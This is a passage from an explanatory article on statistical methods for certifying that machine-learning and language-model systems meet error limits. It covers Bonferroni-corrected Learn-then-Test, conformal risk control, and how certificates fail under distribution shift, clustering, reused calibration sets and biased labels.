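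From the observed error rates, they projected how many calibration alarms it would take for every run to certify something:

| Limit | 885 candidates | 59 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 8,000 | never |
| 2% | more than 8,000 | more than 8,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 500 |

"Never" means that the observed risk was already above 1% at the smallest useful sample, so the model's error rate is too high. At 5%, the problem is that the sample is too small. These projections treat the observed error rates as the true ones and leave out chance variation in a new sample. A candidate whose expected error count only just passes will pass only about half the time, so a user who wants 80% power needs a larger sample than projected.

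On the official split, which used a different model and data preparation, the projections for a 5% limit were only 800 and 500 alarms. The number of labels one system needs therefore does not reliably predict how many another will need, even on the same task.

### Trusting an answer because a computer proved it

In a second study, tests with the Bonferroni correction certified nothing until a better model made more of the cases usable. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to decide which of a language model's answers to trust. The model solves each problem 32 times. A second model, the formalizer, translates the most common answers into Lean statements, and a program tries to prove them. The system accepts a proved answer if three measures exceed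 their thresholds. One measure is how much more common the proved answer was than any unproved answer. Five values for each threshold give a grid of 125 combinations.

The limit was 15%, δ was 5%, and each calibration set held 151 problems. The Bonferroni level is 0.05/125, or 0.0004, so a candidate must accept at least

ln(2,500) / (−ln 0.85) ≈ 48.1,

or 49 problems, without a single error. But the formalizer's statements led to a proof for only about 28% of problems, which is about 42 of the 151. Accepting every proved answer would not have been enough, even if all of them had been right. Across 20 random divisions of the data, the Bonferroni procedure certified nothing.

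Choosing one threshold combination on a separate development set of 76 problems lowers the minimum to 19 error-free answers. This version certified 12 of the 20 divisions. In one division that Bourigault and colleagues report in detail, the best candidate accepted 35 answers with 1 error. With the correction, the upper bound on its error rate is 25.7%. If it had been the only candidate, the bound would have been about 13%, which is below the limit.

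The corrected test would still have failed with a coarser grid. Three values per threshold give 27 candidates, and the upper bound for the same 1 error in 35 is then about 22%. A better formalizer did help. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, found proofs for 79% of problems. Bonferroni then certified 17 of 20 divisions, and the development-set version certified all 20. The system accepted about 48% of test problems, and 98% of those answers were right. A larger model from the same family found proofs for only 64% of problems, and Bonferroni certified 13 divisions. The number of labelled problems did not change, so the gain came entirely from using a model that made more of them usable.

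A user with a 15% error limit didn't need Lean in this experiment. The model's most common answer was right on 91% of all problems, and the upper bound on its error rate averaged 13.8% on the test sets. It is worth checking whether a simple rule meets the limit before enlarging a calibration set to certify an elaborate one.

### Reducing the number of tests

Using a smaller grid requires no extra labels and leaves the guarantee unchanged, but some of the excluded settings may be better than those that remain.

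The procedure can leave most answers unaccepted when the calibration set is small. In Balaji's experiments on real models, the calibration sets held only 67 to 158 problems, and the error limit was three quarters of each model's error rate. Testing up to 20 thresholds with Bonferroni led the system to accept 5% of answers on average. Cutting the grid to five thresholds raised this to 7%. Testing a single threshold, chosen in advance so that enough answers were likely to meet it, gave 10%. Continuing from that threshold in a fixed order gave 16%.

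Even when some settings are certified, a large grid can make the system more cautious than the user intended. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested 315 rules for accepting an image classifier's answers and corrected for all of them. With a 5% limit, about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) divided δ among only five tests, one per overlapping group of questions. The system answered 58.4% of questions without the correction and 47.8% with it, and neither version exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials.

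Dropping the correction is risky, as the alarm data show. With the 59-threshold grid and a 5% limit, Syed and Yasaei also tried the exact bound without a correction. The procedure chose a policy in 14 runs, and 3 of these policies exceeded the limit on test data. With Bonferroni, none of the 14 chosen policies did.

### More labels or a looser limit

A user can collect more labels without changing the limit or the failure probability, but the power table shows how many are needed when a setting's risk is close to the limit. A user who might add labels after a failed test must plan for that beforehand, because testing the enlarged set at the full δ gives bad settings another chance to pass. They could allow a 2.5% failure probability for each of two tests, or use the betting method from the previous section.

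Loosening the limit needs no labels, but the harm can grow much faster than the limit. In the alarm study, raising the limit from 5% to 10% let the 885-candidate grid certify all 15 pooled runs instead of 11. However, the number of genuine alarms silenced rose from 105 to 690 out of 4,323 (2.4% to 16%), counting each alarm once for each of three trained models. The increase was this large because the certified risk is the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, and the looser policies silenced far more alarms.

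Raising δ from 5% to 10% helped only a little. The held-out version certified two more runs with 885 candidates and one more with 59.

### Controlling the share of bad settings

A user can also accept a weaker guarantee called false-discovery-rate control, which limits the expected fraction of bad settings in the certified set. The fraction counts as zero if the set is empty. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. As Farzaneh and Simeone describe it, the user sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at or below kδ/N, and certifies the k settings with the smallest p-values.

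The five prompts with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 errors have p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.026, 0.124 and 0.455, and the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure certifies three prompts, one more than Bonferroni. If all five prompts had 4 errors, it would certify all of them, and Bonferroni would certify none. But when only one candidate is good, the weaker guarantee rarely helps, because that candidate usually still has to meet the Bonferroni level of δ/N.

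The procedure's guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a suitable sense. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For 100 candidates that sum is about 5.2, so the threshold for the smallest p-value is stricter than under Bonferroni.

The weaker guarantee can offer almost no protection to someone who deploys a single setting. Suppose 90 of 100 settings easily meet the limit, and the other ten are just above it and are the fastest. Once the 90 have passed, the p-value threshold for each bad setting is about 4.55%. If the ten err independently, at least one passes in about 37% of runs. A user who always deploys the fastest certified setting would then exceed the limit that often, even though on average only about 0.5% of the certified settings are bad.

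A related method, conformal selection, applies the same procedure to individual answers instead of settings, and limits the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted. It compares each new answer's score with the scores of wrong answers in the calibration set, so the p-values are coarse when there are few wrong answers. With 25 wrong answers and a 10% limit, Balaji shows that the method must accept either at least 38.5% of the new answers or none. Even with the limit set at each model's overall error rate, it accepted nothing in 74% of runs on average. An accurate model makes this worse because it produces fewer wrong answers to compare with.

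### Bounding the risk only on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, drop the failure probability altogether. Their method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α, where the expectation covers both the next case and the draw of the calibration set. It picks the least cautious setting for which

(n R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average calibration loss and B is the largest possible loss. The formula treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. If no setting qualifies, the method uses the most cautious one, which must meet the limit on every case. It therefore never returns an empty result.

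The proof uses symmetry. If the user could also see the next case, they could choose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases. Each of these cases is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss of this setting on the next case is at most α. The actual rule always chooses a setting at least as cautious, so its expected loss is no higher, provided that more caution never increases the loss on any case.

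The adjustment is tiny. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates with 1,000 cases and a 10% limit, the observed risk can be as high as 9.91%. With 200 cases and a 5% limit, the rule allows 9 errors, while a single exact test allows 4.

However, this rule gives individual users little protection. If our user set a fine-grained threshold for missed diagnoses with it, the true risk would average just under 5% over many calibration sets, but about 45% of those sets would produce a threshold with a risk above 5%, and one in 20 would produce a threshold with a risk of almost 8% or more. In an experiment on outlining intestinal polyps with a 10% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average risk of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation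 between splits is noise from the 781 test images.

An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many similar systems and cares about their total number of errors, but it is a poor fit for a hospital that will calibrate one alarm system and must keep its errors below a fixed limit.

The method also doesn't cover selective risk or a choice among prompts, because neither meets the monotone requirement. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example of a non-monotone loss for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with stability, which roughly means that removing one calibration case barely changes the risk of the chosen setting. The user then has to show that their selection rule is stable.

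Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, take a different approach and calculate how far the expected loss can exceed the limit on a finite grid. For losses between 0 and 1, m settings and n cases, the excess is at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2 √(2n ln(2m)) ).

A user can subtract this excess from the limit beforehand and aim for the lower target, if the fallback setting's true risk also meets that target. With 100 settings and 200 cases, the excess term is 12.6 percentage points, so this approach cannot guarantee a 5% limit. With 10,000 cases it is 1.8 points, and a setting qualifies if its observed error rate is at most about 3.2%. The exact binomial test with Bonferroni would allow about 4.3% and gives the stronger guarantee. The weaker guarantee therefore has no advantage here, partly because the formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality.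 Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that an excess of order √(ln m / n) is unavoidable for the unadjusted rule in the worst case, so a sharper formula could not eliminate the excess that comes with a large grid.

### When nothing should be certified

An empty result is the right answer when the candidates don't meet the limit and the user has a safe alternative. In intensive care, the alternative is to let the alarms keep sounding. With a 2% limit and the 59-threshold grid, Syed and Yasaei found that Bonferroni certified no threshold in any of the 15 runs. Choosing the largest threshold whose observed risk met the limit produced a policy in 13 runs, but 7 of those policies had a risk above 2% on test data.

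The refusals also had a drawback, since the exact bound without a correction chose a policy in six runs, and all six policies stayed within the limit on test data. Whether silencing more false alarms would justify the risk depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with constant false alarms, which a p-value doesn't measure.

An empty result is informative about the candidates only if they had a realistic chance of passing. The corrected test in the Lean study needed 49 proved answers and had about 42, so it would almost certainly have returned nothing even if every proved answer had been correct. Bourigault and colleagues could have predicted this by counting proofs, before comparing any answer with its label.

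## What can go wrong after a setting has been certified?

The guarantee covers only the average loss of the setting that passed the test. It assumes that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, that the calibration cases are independent, and that their labels are correct. If any of these assumptions fails, the setting's average loss in use can exceed the limit, and the p-value will not show it.

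### New kinds of cases

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often certificates fail when a system meets kinds of cases missing from the calibration set. One real task was to detect abnormal sounds from factory machines, with 200 clips from each of seven machine types. The other was to detect AI-generated images, with 800 real images and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. They also simulated six groups of cases with different error rates.

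In each task, the system answered only when a risk score was below a threshold. Zhou and Wang chose the threshold with the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson or betting bound, a Bonferroni correction and a δ of 10%. They then compared two ways of dividing the same data. A random split puts every group in both the calibration and the test set. A grouped split tests the system only on fakes or machines of kinds that the calibration set lacked. The table shows how often the error rate on test data exceeded the limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

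| Data | Error limit | Random splits | Grouped splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated groups | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Simulated groups | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Simulated groups | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Generated images | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Generated images | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Machine sounds | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% for three of four scoring methods |

The betting bound gave similar results. Hoeffding's bound rarely certified anything, so it had few chances to fail. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate without a bound failed in 44% to 51% of the simulated-group splits, whether the splits were random or grouped.

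The rates of 2% and 6% for images are below δ, but they are averages over random choices of which generators to leave out. At the 20% limit, the threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three generators that were hardest to detect. It failed in 21% of splits with two of them and in every split with all three. Only one in 35 random choices of three generators from seven includes all three of the hardest. The averages don't apply to a company whose users all switch to a hard generator, because that change isn't random. For the machine sounds, one machine type, the valve, caused nearly all the failures.

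Much smaller changes can also invalidate a certificate. Brom and Weigang calibrated Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text, on English requests with a 95% accuracy target. Its accepted answers in English were right 96.2% of the time, 1.2 percentage points above the target. They then applied the same threshold to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. Jev met the target in only eight of them, those where its accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. Typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but that was enough to make it miss the target in 9 of 12 test conditions.

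How much change a certified setting can tolerate depends on how far its true error rate is below the limit. A user who expects the cases to change can deploy the certified setting with the lowest error rate instead of the most efficient one. This won't help with a much harder task. When Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school mathematics to other kinds of questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in 40 of 45 combinations where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

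The more reliable remedy is to label recent cases and run the procedure again. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of requests in which new topics appeared or some labels swapped meanings. With the original model and threshold, accuracy was below the target in 94% to 96% of the later windows of 500 requests. Running Learn-then-Test again in every window reduced that share to 37% for new topics and 21% for swapped labels, but people had to label 30.2% and 57.2% of requests, respectively.

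### Errors concentrated in one group

Even when the population stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across it. Suppose a model misreads 2% of X-rays from adults, who make up 90% of patients, and 30% of X-rays from children. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, so it meets a 5% limit despite the much higher rate for children.

A user can instead certify each group separately. This also protects against a change in the mix of known groups, because the overall error rate among answered cases is a weighted average of the groups' rates. If every group's rate is at or below 5%, the rate for any mix of them is too. Certifying groups separately doesn't protect against a new group.

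*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* arranges overlapping groups in a tree, such as all science questions at the top and easy, medium and hard ones below. Each group has its own threshold. A new question is first checked against the threshold for its smallest group. If it fails, it is checked against the threshold for the next larger group. The larger group's threshold has to be calibrated on questions that failed in the smaller groups, because these are harder than average.

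The researchers tested this on school science questions with a 10% error limit. Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the questions with a single threshold for all of them, compared with 47.8% with the group method. When the researchers changed the mix of questions, the error rate with the single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores were less informative, answered 29.4% of the questions with a single threshold and 8.4% with the group method. The group method therefore reduced the number of questions answered by 71% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B.

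The method's guarantee is not fully justified, because the method tries 100 thresholds in each group but divides δ only by the number of groups. With five groups, a full Bonferroni correction would use δ/500. Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of splits, more than the 5% that δ allows. The uncorrected search and noise in the test error are more likely explanations than the study's, which is that the exact bound is loose with few cases. A loose bound would lead to fewer failures.

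Small groups often have too few cases to be certified. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, our user's 200 cases will include about 20 from it. With no errors in 20 cases, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 13.9%, even if its test gets the full δ of 5%. To reach the 59 cases that a 5% limit requires, the user would have to label about 590 random cases or collect cases specifically from that group. Those targeted cases can be used for the group's own test, but adding them to the main calibration set would make it less representative of the population.

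The same arithmetic applies to the hierarchical study, which includes any group with at least 30 questions. With five groups, a 10% limit and δ at 5%, a group needs 44 answers without an error to be certified. Thirty answers without an error would give an upper bound of 14.2% on its error rate.

### Cases that come in clusters

The binomial test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose our user's 200 cases are four X-rays from each of 50 patients, and the model gets a patient's X-rays either all right or all wrong. The calibration set then contains only 50 independent results. The test still allows four errors, so a setting can pass only if the model misreads at most one patient's X-rays. A setting with a true error rate just above 5% would pass 28% of the time, compared with 2.6% if the cases were independent.

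Cases from the same patient are usually less alike than this. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two cases from the same cluster. If ρ is 0.3, the 200 X-rays are worth about 105 independent ones. Large clusters lose much more. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 600 segments of brain recordings, with 20 per person and a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 48.

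The correlation has to be between errors, not confidence scores. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows the difference for a related problem, estimating a cutoff that 90% of a population falls below. In a simulation with 50 clusters of four, the scores had a correlation of 0.6, but the correlation in whether they fell below the cutoff was only 0.32. The 200 cases were therefore equivalent to about 102 independent ones, while using the score correlation would have given 71. Noonan also gives an example where the scores are uncorrelated but whether they fall below the cutoff is correlated.

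The formula is an approximation, so putting n_eff into the exact test doesn't give an exact guarantee. A user who needs one can randomly pick one case per patient, or average each patient's losses and treat the average as a single loss between 0 and 1, using the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. Both methods give every patient equal weight. With 50 patients and no errors, both give a p-value of 0.077 for a 5% limit. Certifying that limit takes at least 59 patients, however many X-rays each one has.

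The intensive-care alarms had this problem because the 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. As a check, Syed and Yasaei resampled whole recordings 2,000 times, which changed none of their certification decisions. They don't treat the check as a second guarantee. If none of the silenced alarms was genuine, every resample also has an error rate of zero, however few alarms there were. The data also don't identify patients, so different recordings may come from the same person.

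### What δ says about an issued certificate

A δ of 5% limits the chance, before the user draws the calibration set, that the procedure will certify a bad setting, so it doesn't tell the user that a certified setting has a 95% chance of being good.

A large share of certificates can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one setting on 200 cases, with α and δ both at 5%. The true error rate is just above 5% for 900 of the settings and 2% for the other 100. About 24 of the bad settings and 63 of the good ones pass. Only 2.4% of the teams certify a bad setting, which is within the 5% limit that δ sets, but about 28% of the certificates are wrong. If all 1,000 settings were just above the error limit, about 26 would pass, and every certificate would be wrong.

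The share of wrong certificates also depends on how far the bad settings exceed the error limit. If each of the 900 bad settings had an error rate of 8%, we would expect fewer than one to pass.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to select recordings of simulated robots as training data, with a limit on the share of unsafe recordings. The guarantee limits the probability that the procedure both issues a certificate and selects a set whose unsafe share exceeds the limit. The certificate covers only the selected recordings, not the behaviour of a robot trained on them.

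Retesting certified settings on new cases removes most of the wrong certificates. If each of the 87 teams with a certificate tested its setting on another 200 cases, we would expect about 40 of the 63 good settings to pass again, but fewer than one of the 24 bad ones.

### Using the same calibration cases again

A certified setting can be used for any number of predictions without new calibration data, because the guarantee limits its risk over the whole population. Standard conformal prediction, by contrast, typically needs a new calibration set for each prediction to keep its guarantee. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) explains this requirement and proposes a correction that allows reuse.

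The Learn-then-Test guarantee can fail when the user tests new candidates on old calibration cases. Suppose a team writes a new prompt every month and tests it on the same 200 cases, with an error limit of 5% and the full 5% significance level each time. If every prompt has a true error rate just above the limit and the prompts err independently, the chance that at least one passes within a year is more than a quarter. The chance is higher if the team studies the errors and rewrites the prompt to fix them, because each new prompt is then tailored to those 200 cases.

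The team could plan for 12 tests and run each at level δ/12, so that a prompt passes with at most 2 errors. This correction is valid for prompts written without using the calibration results. It is also valid for prompts written in response to failed tests if someone else keeps the labels, reports only "pass" or "fail", and ends the testing at the first pass. Until then, the team has heard only "fail", so the calibration data can't influence which prompt it writes next. If the team wants to see the individual errors, it needs new cases for the next test.

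Reusing calibration cases doesn't always do visible harm. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) studies prediction in several stages, where each stage uses only the cases that remain from the one before. In one example, reusing the same calibration cases at every stage gave a rate of 24.4%, slightly below the 25% target, while using fresh cases gave 27.3%. In another simulation, reuse caused no detectable failure.

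### Changes to the model or prompt

A certificate applies to one complete system, including the model version, the prompt and any documents the model can search. If the user changes any of these, the result is a new, untested candidate.

Sometimes the user can certify the new version without new labels. It can be wrong where the old version was right only if their outputs differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where the outputs differ.

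The user can estimate the share of cases where the two versions give different outputs from unlabelled cases. Suppose the old version made 2 errors in 200 labelled cases, and the new version gives a different output on 5 of 1,000 new unlabelled cases. With a failure probability of 2.5% for each bound, the old version's error rate is at most 3.57% and the share of changed outputs is at most 1.16%. These add up to 4.73%, so the new version meets the 5% limit with a total failure probability of 5%. The user has to choose this split of δ in advance, and the argument applies to the error rate over all cases, not to selective risk.

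The guarantee can also fail if the system changes how it picks answers after certification. Balaji certified thresholds on single answers to mathematics problems, then had the model write 32 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. For one model and score, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit. Picking the highest score favours wrong answers that happen to score well. Calibrating on answers picked in the same way restores the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main combinations of model and score.

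### Wrong labels

The procedure counts an error when the model's output differs from the recorded label. If the label is wrong, the count can be too high or too low.

Random labelling mistakes mostly make good settings fail. In a yes-or-no task where 3% of labels are wrong at random, a setting with a true error rate of 2% appears to have an error rate of 4.9%, so it will rarely pass a test with a 5% limit.

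Labelling mistakes that agree with the model are more dangerous. They can occur when labellers see the model's answer first and accept it too readily. If a setting makes 6 errors in 200 cases and the labels hide 2 of them, its p-value falls from 0.124 to 0.026, and it passes. Adding more cases won't help if their labels have the same bias. The user can hide the model's answers during labelling and ask a second expert to check a random sample, including cases where the label and the model agree. Labels written by another model need the bias correction described earlier.

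### Rare but severe losses

The average loss can also meet the limit while some individual losses far exceed it. If a network delivers 85% of its data packets in 4 milliseconds and the rest in 40, the average delay is 9.4 milliseconds. This meets a 10-millisecond limit, although the delay for 15% of packets is four times the limit.

Quantile Learn-then-Test limits a percentile of the loss instead of its average. Farzaneh and Simeone define the quantile risk as the smallest value t for which

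P(loss ≤ t) ≥ 1 − q.

If q is 10%, this is the 90th percentile of the loss. They compute an upper confidence bound on it from the sorted calibration losses, convert the bound to a p-value and run the rest of the procedure as usual.

For a limit fixed in advance, the exact binomial test also works. The user scores each packet 1 if its delay exceeds 10 milliseconds and 0 otherwise, then tests whether the rate of late packets is at most 10%. With 200 independent packets and δ at 5%, a setting passes if at most 12 are late.

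Farzaneh and Simeone compared ordinary Learn-then-Test with the quantile version on their wireless scheduler, using one calibration set. Ordinary Learn-then-Test chose a setting whose average delay was below 10 milliseconds but whose 90th percentile was above it. The quantile version kept the 90th percentile below 10 milliseconds. Its average delay was also lower, partly because ordinary Learn-then-Test had picked the certified setting with the highest reward, not the one with the shortest delay.

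A limit on the 90th percentile does not cap how long the slowest 10% of packets take. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) bounds the whole distribution of losses, so it can also limit the average loss in the worst part of that distribution. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such measures to choose prompts. These bounds can be very cautious, and *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that the 2022 method often overestimates the risk.

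Percentiles are not very useful when each answer is simply right or wrong. The user can instead set a separate, stricter limit for severe errors, such as a missed tumour, and require each setting to meet both limits. Certifying even a single candidate at a limit of 0.5% on severe errors takes at least 598 cases with no severe errors among them.

### What to report with a certificate

Readers can check a certificate only if they know how the user obtained it. For the earlier example with five prompts, a report could contain the following:

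| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and population | model version, full prompts, and the source and dates of the cases |
| Grid | five prompts, fixed before anyone used the calibration labels |
| Calibration set | 200 cases, one per customer |
| Risk limit and failure probability | α = 5%, δ = 5% |
| Bound | exact binomial, one-sided |
| Correction | Bonferroni, with a level of 0.01 per prompt |
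| Errors | 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 |
| Certified | the prompts with 2 and 3 errors |
| Earlier tests on these cases | none |
| Chance of passing | 43% for a prompt with a true error rate of 2% |

If the system answers only some cases, the report should also give the number of answers at each threshold, because the bound depends on it. Zhou and Wang recommend that studies describe how they split the data, repeat the procedure over many splits, and include random splits for comparison. If the limit fails only in grouped splits, the cause is probably the change in cases rather than a programming error.

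Such studies should also state how often the procedure certified nothing, as Balaji advises, because a method that rarely certifies any setting will also rarely certify one whose error exceeds the limit.
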